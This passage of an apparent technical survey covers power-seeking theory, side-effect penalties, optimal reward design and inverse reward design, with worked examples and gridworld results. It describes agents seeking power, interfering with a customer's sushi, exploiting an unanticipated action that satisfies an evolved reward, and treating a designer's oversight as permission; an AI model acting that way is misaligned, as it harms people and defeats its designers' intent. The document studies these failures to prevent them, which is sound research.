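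POWER is an average over reward functions, so the action that leads to higher POWER may not be optimal for most of them. In the original road example, the junction leads to either A or B for a penalty of 1. If each site makes one payment drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, the direct road pays 5 on average, and going through the junction to the better site pays about 6.67 − 1 = 5.67. But the detour is worthwhile only if site B pays over 1 more than site A, which happens in 40.5% of cases. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action has only a one in three chance of being optimal.

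It also matters who is uncertain. An agent that will learn the payments only at the fork should always go to the junction, because 5.67 is more than 5. Kreps's theory describes agents like this. In Turner's theorem, each agent knows its own reward perfectly, so one that wants site A has no use for site B. The uncertainty belongs to an observer who does not know which reward the agent has.

The theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, but designers do not choose rewards at random. The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller lists site A as ten states, one for each place the agent could settle, the direct road leads to ten of the twelve possible end states, which reverses the result of the earlier comparison.

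In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what decision theory then predicts. He finds biases towards choices that allow more choices later, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, aims that writers on AI risk often expect almost any agent to have. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the view that machine superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

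One reply is that resources are useful because they open up options. Turner and colleagues expect far-sighted optimal agents to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture, so Gallow's criticism is stronger against it than against the theorem about options. Turner and colleagues also concede that designers try to write good rewards, though they say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the symmetry argument does not establish it.

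Another objection is that trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli responded in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by extending the argument to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting such as the reward can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. The extended argument does not show which settings designers will choose.

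### Unknown rewards and unknown roads

POWER treats the reward as unknown and the transitions as known. If the agent does not know which roads are open, it also does not know how many options are on its menu. Suppose the road from the fork to site B is closed with probability 0.3. Then the fork's POWER is 2/3 if the road is open and 1/2 if it is closed, or 0.62 on average. Nehring (1999) provides a framework that separates these two kinds of uncertainty. An action gives the agent a different menu in each state of the world, and the agent may also be unsure of its taste.

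An unlisted state causes trouble for both. Without site C in the model, the fork scores 2/3 when it should score 3/4. Turner and colleagues illustrate a related difficulty with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say the buyer has the power to win. They address this by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. If an agent can reach five end states but knows the way to only three, its POWER with the same evenly spread rewards falls from 5/6 to 3/4. Such an agent can gain POWER by exploring as well as by moving, but it cannot calculate in advance how much it would gain from exploring unless it has some idea how many routes it is missing.

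### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

A designer can protect things the reward leaves out by also rewarding the agent for keeping options open. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. A designer who tries to list everything the robot should leave alone will probably forget something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that a broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. They add a reward for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards.

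Each possible future task is to reach one goal state. The extra reward in state s is

β · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N],

where F(i) is the probability of task i, N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach its goal from s, and β sets the importance of future tasks. A goal that the agent can no longer reach contributes nothing. The agent receives this amount in full when its current task ends, and 1 − γ times as much at each earlier step. All goal states are equally likely, and the designer picks the highest β that still lets the agent finish its current task.

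An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and once it has lost the reward for doing so, the reward no longer discourages it from setting the kitchen on fire. The future-tasks reward would fall much more for a fire than for a few broken eggs.

Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible also gives it a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose a customer will eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt unless the agent takes it away. Two future tasks are equally likely, one that needs the sushi uneaten and one that needs it eaten. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.45β from the next step onward if it lets the customer eat. It earns 0.855β if it keeps the sushi from the customer forever, because both tasks remain possible. POWER measures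 the same incentive when its reward distribution is a set of single-goal rewards.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. If the agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent therefore cannot get more credit for a task than it would by default. In the sushi example, the task that needs uneaten sushi now gives no credit, since the customer eats the sushi by default. The agent gets 0.405β for keeping the sushi and still gets 0.45β for letting it go. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy beats the baseline when outcomes involve no chance and there is no other reward.

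Experiments tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent passes a sushi belt. In others, it has to get past a vase, move a box without pushing it into a corner, or collect coins without trapping two or three boxes. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
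|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory when there were as few as three boxes. The neural network could handle that case and avoided about two thirds of the side effects. These worlds isolate the behaviour clearly but are too simple to show how the method would perform outside them.

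A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in a more complex setting, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated extra reward, the agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task. This suggests that a designer may not need a carefully chosen list of future tasks.

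The baseline is hard to determine when events are random. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and keep the vase intact on the others, so it needs to know what would have happened this time. Krakovna and colleagues see no way to find that out except in a simulator, which can replay the same random events.

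Comparing with inaction from the start can also lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have fallen and broken by default. Comparing with inaction from the previous step avoids this but creates a different failure. If the agent leaves a door open on its way out and the wind is about to knock over a vase, the broken vase is now the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the comparison from the start and use the main reward to specify which effects the designer wants to keep.

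The method can protect a vase that the designer forgot, as long as the agent's model includes the states in which the vase is intact. It gives no weight to goals outside that model. An agent whose model omits site C loses nothing by blocking the only road to it, unless the same road also leads to a place in the model. Because of the baseline, the agent also earns nothing for gaining abilities it would not have had by default, so the future-tasks reward gives it no reason to open the door at the junction.

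## Choosing a reward for a distribution of environments

The future-tasks reward uses the same formula for every agent. A designer can instead test many rewards on a particular agent and keep the one that leads it to earn the most true reward. The chosen reward may be quite different from the true reward if the agent cannot plan far ahead.

Suppose the agent in the running example looks only one step ahead, counting just the penalty for that step and the payoff where it ends. At p = 0.6 it values "direct" at 6 and "junction" at −1, so it goes direct and earns 6 on average. If the designer adds a bonus of more than 7 for reaching the junction, the agent goes there instead. From the junction, it can see which site pays 10 by looking one step ahead, so its true total, excluding the bonus, rises to 9.

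### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first posed this choice as an optimisation problem. Singh and colleagues later extended it to environments whose state the agent cannot fully see. The best designed reward is

r* = arg max over r in R_A of E[ F(h) ], with M drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), M⟩.

The terms are as follows:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its memory and all its settings. Only its reward can vary.
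- R_A is the set of rewards this agent is able to use. It must include the true reward, translated into a signal the agent can receive at each step.
- P is a probability distribution over environments M in which the designer wants the agent to do well.
- h is the history of the agent's whole life in environment M, during which it learns from the reward r.
- F(h) is the true reward for that life. When evolution is the designer, F might count offspring.

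The expectation averages over the environments and over chance events within each life. Since F covers the whole life, early mistakes count, so a reward that speeds up learning can score higher than one that would eventually lead to better behaviour.

By definition, r* does at least as well as the true reward on average over P, because the true reward is one of the candidates. This guarantee doesn't extend to a reward found by an incomplete search, or to an environment that P leaves out.

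*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the formula for a single environment. This is equivalent to a formula for a distribution of environments, because a single environment can begin with a random draw that decides which of several environments the agent is in.

### Rewarding what the environments share

*Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) describes a set of mazes in which the door's position varies but is usually in the right half of the room. A designer who knew the position could reward the agent for approaching the door, but one who knows only the distribution can reward it for moving right and must leave it to find the door itself.

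Singh and colleagues expect that, in general, the designed reward should capture what the environments have in common and the agent should learn the rest during its life. In the running example, both environments have a fork but differ in which site is better. A bonus for reaching the fork therefore helps the one-step agent in both environments. A bonus for site B would either be too small to change the agent's choice at the fork or send it to the wrong site in environment 1.

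The 2009 paper tests the idea on an agent that needs food and water, which lie in two randomly chosen corners of a grid. The true reward counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 designed rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. All those that beat the best direct translation of the true reward penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Thirst penalties helped only within a narrow range around this difference of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty but made drinking so attractive that it ate too little.

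### The Boxes experiment

The 2010 paper tests whether the best reward function might reward something that brings no food at the time. The environment is a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners. The six possible placements are equally likely, and the placement stays the same throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats on the step after opening the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Every meal adds 1 to the true reward and leaves the agent full for one step.

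The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. The designed reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such rewards. They tested each with several learning and exploration rates and used the best rates for that reward, so that none scored poorly merely because the settings suited another.

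In the constant condition, lives lasted 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the step condition, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table gives the best reward found for each condition.

| State of the agent and the boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
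| Hungry, one box just opened, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both rewards give the agent an incentive to open boxes. In the step condition, the incentive is a smaller penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05, which is enough to make the agent practise opening boxes while they are empty. When the food arrives, the agent has already learned where the boxes are and how to reach them.

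In both conditions, the best reward led to more meals than the best direct translation, which had one value for being full and another for being hungry. With the best reward, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer. With the direct translation, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close. With some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more often but neglected to eat.

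The agent's estimates start close to zero, so a small penalty for hunger makes it optimistic about untried actions, and it explores. The designer could get the same effect by starting the estimates higher. A direct translation that gave 0 for hunger did far worse than the best one. The reward for opening boxes did better still, but exploration of this kind cannot explain that improvement, because the best direct translation also penalised hunger.

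The experiment is weaker evidence that a search will pick out what environments share, because the candidate rewards could not depend on location. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction in the food-and-water world. He evolved small programs that computed the reward. Letting them use the agent's position as well as its hunger and thirst improved the result only slightly. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables slowed the search relatively little. These early results come from one small world, but they fit the prediction that facts specific to one environment are of little use in a reward meant for many.

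### Rewards for agents with limits

Sorg and colleagues ask when designing a separate reward is worth the effort. They compare six kinds of agent that differ in their reward and other settings, such as how far ahead they plan.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the true reward | A | B | C |
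| Agent receives the best designed reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table can never lower the true reward, because each move widens the set of agents the designer chooses from. Sorg and colleagues' main claim is that E is often strictly better than B, so a designed reward can recover part of the true reward lost to the agent's limits.

Finding B or E exactly is usually intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D. This comparison doesn't show whether better settings would have helped as much as a better reward. The Boxes experiment comes closer to comparing B with E, since it adjusted the learning and exploration rates for every reward.

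Their first experiment limits how far ahead the agent can plan. A bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three corridors, with a worm at the far end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The true reward is 1 per worm. The bird can see the worm but may need to plan eight steps ahead to reach it. A bird that plans fewer steps often finds no path to the worm and moves at random.

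The designed reward includes a term for eating and a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently. The bonus is a weight times 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The value of 1 − 1/c is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago, so the bird keeps touring the corridors instead of wandering.

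Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the designed reward made no difference, because the bird acts at random. From depth 8 onwards the true reward already led to the best behaviour. In between, the designed reward helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it cannot see a worm until reaching it and does not remember which corridors it has just checked. Its model of the world predicts food where it has found food before, but the next worm will be somewhere else.

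| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0000086 | About 116,000 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best designed reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

With the true reward, the bird gets stuck and does far worse than one that moves at random. The best designed reward gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing what the bird has not done lately. The bird's model is still wrong, but with this reward the bird earns about 65% as much as the unbounded agent, which keeps a belief about where the worm might be and plans with it.

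### Why an unbounded agent needs no separate reward

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a designed reward is of no use to an unbounded agent. With no limits on the agent, the designer can choose any rule that maps histories to actions, including the one that earns the most true reward, and no change of reward can improve on that rule. A designed reward therefore has less to correct when an agent has fewer limits. (Their text compares E with F, but the reason they give applies to C and F, and Sorg states it for that pair in his thesis.)

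Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about evolution from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood how the world works would do best caring only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding benefits from also wanting food and sex.

To be unbounded in this sense, an agent needs beliefs that match the distribution by which the designer judges it, as well as enough computing power. Suppose an agent plans perfectly but believes that p = 0.95, when the designer knows that environment 1 occurs only 60% of the time. The agent takes the direct route and earns 6 on average. A bonus of more than 0.5 at the junction changes its route and raises the average to 9. The conjecture therefore applies only to agents whose beliefs match the designer's distribution.

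One danger of rewarding a means is that a bonus that helps a limited agent can mislead a better one. Suppose the designer gives the one-step agent a bonus of 8 at the junction and later replaces it with an agent that plans to the end. The new agent values the junction at 9 + 8 = 17 and goes there even when p = 0.95, although going direct would then earn 0.5 more, not counting the bonus.

Here the designer can avoid the problem by giving a reward of 10 on arrival at the junction and subtracting 10 on the next step. Both agents then value "junction" at 9, and both switch to the direct road when p exceeds 0.9. Rewards that cancel out in this way are called shaping rewards, and they never change which policy is best.

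Singh and colleagues argue that this property is also a weakness. The effect of a shaping reward on a learning agent fades with experience, so in the step condition of the Boxes experiment the agent might stop opening boxes before the food arrived. A bird that cannot see its worms also needs a lasting reason to keep searching, because the policy that is best under its faulty model leaves it stuck. Sorg found that for some agents and environments, other designed rewards work better than even the best shaping reward.

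### Dependence on the agent and the test worlds

Small changes to the agent's situation can completely change the best designed reward. Sorg shows this with a grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm gives a true reward of 0.04 and eating a fish gives 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning this takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best designed reward rewards the agent for eating worms and heavily penalises it for eating fish, because the agent would learn to fish too late to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best designed reward does the opposite. An agent that takes random actions more often needs a longer lifetime for fishing to be worth learning.

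Under the true reward, a fish is worth 25 worms in all these cases. A designer who misjudges the agent's lifetime could therefore choose a reward that makes the agent avoid fish permanently.

Sorg and colleagues ran a first test of whether a reward suits more than one world. In one world, the agent cannot tell where it is inside a dark room. In another, a fan blows it away from its food. In both, the best reward penalises the agent for visiting places that its model predicts badly, so it takes a longer route around them. They then gave the agent in each world the reward they had found for the other.

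| Reward given to the agent | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best possible behaviour | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The swap barely reduced performance. This is encouraging, but both worlds are tiny grids with the same kind of agent and an obstacle it can walk around. Sorg and colleagues built both worlds and chose the reward's components with the agent's weakness in mind. A designer who did not know the weakness would have had to search a much larger set of rewards.

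They also tried a standard problem that they hadn't created themselves, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at all but the coarsest level of detail they tested. This shows that designed rewards can help outside gridworlds, though this reward was designed for a single environment.

There is little evidence on transfer from gridworlds to harder problems. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) addresses a related question about learning algorithms instead of rewards. Some of its experiments train on random gridworlds and test on ten other environments, including a simulated humanoid. These results appear only in an appendix, with a warning that many of the gaps between training and test environments are "unrealistically far" for firm conclusions.

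### Recent searches for rewards

Many recent methods have a language model write candidate rewards as code, train an agent on each and keep the best. *MLREF* (2026) credits the 2010 framework and states its problem with nearly the same formula, but replaces the distribution of environments with a single environment. *Habitats* (2026) also keeps the environment's dynamics fixed while it evolves a population of reward programs. This kind of search does not favor rewards that would work in other environments.

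Two other projects let the search change more. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the program also derives the measure of success from a description of the task, so the designer no longer supplies the true reward. A mistake in the derived measure would affect every comparison between candidates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches jointly over the reward and what the agent observes, a step from agent D towards agent E.

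Wang and colleagues' method chooses subgoals, and shaping rewards that lead the agent from one to the next, to maximise the average true reward after a fixed amount of learning in an environment drawn at random from the distribution. Because each trial is resource-intensive, the method also decides how long to run it. A short run uses fewer resources and may be enough to show that a set of subgoals is poor. However, all the environments must share the same states and actions, so the method cannot handle states that nobody has listed.

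A reward or policy that does well on the tasks used to develop it may do worse on others. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) reviews methods that learn rewards over many tasks and warns that these rewards can harm performance on tasks outside the training distribution. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), most methods did well on the original robot task, but performance fell on unseen ones. The test on unseen tasks reused the trained policy, so it does not show how well a new agent would learn those tasks from the same reward.

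Metoyer (2026) ran a more direct test in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. He used a reward found by search to train new agents on a task that was not part of the search. He published his predictions and methods in advance. Each candidate reward function rewards four events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. Twelve numbers set the size of the reward for each event and how soon the event can be rewarded again. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two gridworld tasks with keys and doors.

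The winning reward function from the evolutionary search gives about 0.16 for the first pickup in each episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box, and nothing for repeats. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on a third task, a corridor with several doors. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training.

| Reward | Average success, new task | Agents that solved it |
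|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward plus a bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed reward for the right key and door events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The rewards found by search helped in the corridor, a task not used in the search, as the theory predicts if the tasks have something in common. But a reward designed by hand, with knowledge of which events mattered in the corridor, did much better there. On one of the two original tasks, where the hand-designed reward had no such knowledge, it scored 0.073 and the evolved reward scored 0.349. Metoyer suggests that in the corridor the evolved reward's only bonus for a door may go to the wrong door, though he did not test this.

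The best evolved candidate scored 0.707 during the search, when each task had only three training runs, but 0.587 on ten new runs per task. A designer who keeps the highest of many noisy scores will tend to pick lucky candidates. However, the three best candidates from the random search scored higher when Metoyer ran them again, so luck in selection may not fully explain the drop.

Metoyer's last test added an action that was absent during the search and instantly satisfied all the agent's artificial needs. Using it at the start gave the agent a reward of 0.64, the most that the evolved reward could give in a whole episode. On one of the original tasks, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved with the task reward alone. The study tested only one new task and one exploit, both in gridworlds, so it cannot show how often rewards found by search transfer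 or fail. However, other searches could fail in the same way, because a search cannot penalise a reward for behaviour that is impossible in its environments.

Metoyer recommends adding such exploits to the environments used in the search, but this only works for exploits that somebody anticipates. Site C presents the same difficulty: if no environment in the designer's distribution contains it, two rewards that treat it in opposite ways get the same score, so the search can't choose between them. Inverse reward design therefore treats the chosen reward as evidence only about the environments the designer had in mind.

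## Reading a designed reward as evidence of what the designer foresaw

An agent that comes across site C, which its designer never considered, can treat its designed reward as no evidence about whether site C is good or bad. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this reasoning into a method for inferring the true reward from the designed one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the ground to be dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to some lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A robot that simply maximises her reward drives straight into the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, written with lava-free ground in mind, and goes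 around.

In the optimal reward problem, the designer chooses a reward that makes up for the agent's limits. Here the limits are the designer's, because Alice can make mistakes and has thought about only some of the places where the robot will go.

### From the designed reward to the true one

The method assumes that the reward for a path is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. A path across eight dirt cells and two grass cells, for instance, has feature counts of 8 and 2. Let w be a possible list of true weights and w̃ the list that Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the paths the robot takes in her training environment when it follows w̃. If w is right, Alice's choice earns a true reward of w · φ̃ there. The probability that she writes w̃ is

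P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best. At β = 2, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write a reward that earns 1 more than another.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior probability of each list of true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

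The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, using the feature counts each would produce. Dividing by Z(w) keeps a list of weights from gaining an advantage just because it scores every path highly. For example, if a list gives every path an extra 5, that multiplies both the exponential for Alice's reward and Z(w) by e^(5β), so their ratio stays the same.

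The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and the robot's belief about that weight stays the same as the prior. The same is true of site C if the designer had only environments 1 and 2 in mind.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem for another reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One adds up the terms for a random sample of rewards. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward by watching someone act well. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, then infers which rewards would explain β demonstrations of that behaviour.

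If the robot then plans by averaging over its posterior, it is planning with the mean reward, which may not help. If the prior treats positive and negative weights on lava alike, the mean weight is zero, and the robot drives through it as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them.

Worst-case planning over rewards depends on where the zero point is. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 5 under one sampled reward, and 9 and 1 under another. Their worst cases are 4 and 1, so the robot takes the first action. If the features are shifted so that the second action is always worth 0, the first is worth −1 or 8, and the robot takes the second, even though the difference between the actions under each reward is the same. In an initial comparison, the zero point that worked best was the average feature counts from the training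 environment. It also helped to take the worst reward separately at each step, because a single sampled reward is unlikely to be pessimistic about every type of ground at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

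In two conditions, the robot had features that identified the type of ground. In the first, it had one feature for each type, including lava, which never appeared in training. In the second, it had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in the test maps one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the designed reward literally could head for the false target. The robot with inverse reward design could not tell which sensor Alice meant to rely on, because either would have produced the same behaviour in training. It therefore went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

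The other two conditions are more realistic, because Alice has no feature for lava and has forgotten that it might exist. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the type of ground. Alice intends rewards of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fits a linear function to 1,000 examples of these three types. In the other, she builds a classifier that labels every cell as one of the three, and assigns her rewards to the labels. Either way, a lava cell gets an arbitrary reward. But lava produces combinations of numbers that did not occur in training, and rewards that penalise those combinations fit Alice's choice as well as rewards that do not. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore avoids lava.

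Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the two conditions with convenient features. The results were similar with the linear function, even though the robot had no name or feature for lava. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method. It sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robot had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on the labels.

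The success without a lava feature is the more impressive result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method by comparing alternatives on the first two conditions, which favours the method there. Some limits apply to all four conditions. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and the researchers expect it to fail if, for instance, the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell. It also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot in these tests always knew which environment Alice had in mind.

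### If the designer did have lava in mind

If Alice had optimised her reward over a distribution of environments, some of them with lava, and still left lava out of the reward, she may have done so on purpose. The following illustration applies Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula to made-up numbers.

Crossing lava has a true reward of either −10 or 0, and the robot considers these equally likely. Alice can write a reward function that omits lava, which sends the robot straight across, or one that penalises lava, which sends it on a detour with a true reward of −1. Lava appears in 20% of environments, and β = 2.

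If Alice had one lava-free environment in mind, both rewards lead to the same behaviour there. She omits lava half the time whether or not it is harmful, so the probability that it is harmful stays at 0.5. The expected penalty for crossing is 5, so the robot makes the detour.

If she had the whole distribution in mind, the exponent contains the average true reward over all environments. When lava is harmful, omitting it costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average and penalising it costs 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The probability that she omits it is

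exp(−4) / [exp(−4) + exp(−0.4)] ≈ 0.027.

When lava is harmless, omitting it causes no loss and penalising it still causes a loss of 0.2, so she omits it with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−0.4)] ≈ 0.599. Given that she left it out, the probability that lava is harmful falls to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.599) ≈ 0.043. The expected loss from crossing is now 0.43, so the robot crosses.

Alternatively, Alice may have designed the reward for a single environment that she drew from the distribution, without the robot knowing which. The robot should then average the likelihood itself over the possible environments. There is a four-in-five chance that her environment had no lava, in which case leaving lava out of the reward is not evidence of how she feels about it.

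| What Alice had in mind | Omits lava if it is harmful | Omits lava if it is harmless | Probability of harm after omission | Expected cost of crossing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lava-free environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | Detour |
| One environment drawn at random | 0.4 | 0.576 | 0.41 | 4.1 | Detour |
| The whole distribution | 0.027 | 0.599 | 0.043 | 0.43 | Cross |

The designed reward and the lava are the same in all three rows. The robot's choice depends on what it believes about Alice's foresight.

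An agent that overestimates its designer's foresight risks treating an oversight as permission. If Alice was thinking of one lava-free environment but the robot believes she considered the whole distribution, the robot expects to lose 0.43 by crossing, when the correct expected loss is 5. With the numbers above, a robot that is unsure which of the two she considered should cross only if it is at least 92% sure that it was the whole distribution.

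The robot should also be slow to draw conclusions about rare hazards. If lava appears in 5% of environments instead of 20%, the probability of harm falls only to 0.36, even when Alice considered every environment. Forgetting a rare hazard lowers the designer's average result only slightly, so the formula predicts that she will do it more often. Assuming that she is less skilled has a similar effect. With β = 1 and lava in 20% of environments, the probability is 0.21. The robot makes the detour in both cases.

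Planning for the worst case partly protects against a mistaken view of the designer, but how much depends on the sample size. If the probability of harm is 0.043, a sample of ten rewards has a 35% chance of including one in which lava is harmful, and a sample of 100 has a 99% chance.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses no model of the designer. It assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the designed one, and trains the agent for the worst true reward that meets this condition. This improved worst-case rewards in five test environments. But someone still has to choose the correlation, and setting it too high could make the agent overconfident in much the same way.

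### Reasons for leaving something out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

Likewise, an omission from a reward is informative only if the designer could have included the missing item. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the agent knows which rewards were available to the designer. If Alice's software gave her no way to penalise lava, she would omit it with probability 1 whether or not lava was harmful. The probability of harm would therefore stay at 0.5, no matter how many environments with lava she had considered.

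People also leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, which *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives as a reason instructions to robots are rarely complete. Alice may think lava is too obviously dangerous to mention. If she expects the robot to avoid it whatever she writes, she will also expect both rewards to lead to the same detour. She then omits lava half the time whether or not it is harmful, so the omission is again no evidence either way.

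Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate a designer's uncertainty into two kinds. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of the facts, such as not knowing that there is lava. Specification uncertainty remains even when the designer knows the facts, because she has not had time to write everything down. They assume she could describe her preferences given enough time. On this view, Alice may know about lava and dislike it, and still give the robot a reward that doesn't mention it.

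They also point out that the state of the world is evidence about what people want, since people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves. A well-worn path around the lava, for example, would suggest that people avoid it. This evidence doesn't depend on what the designer remembered to include in the reward.

### Putting new environments in front of the designer

The simplest way to find out what an omission means is to ask the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to dealing with badly specified rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method in which the robot proposes a new environment and the designer revises her reward to work there.

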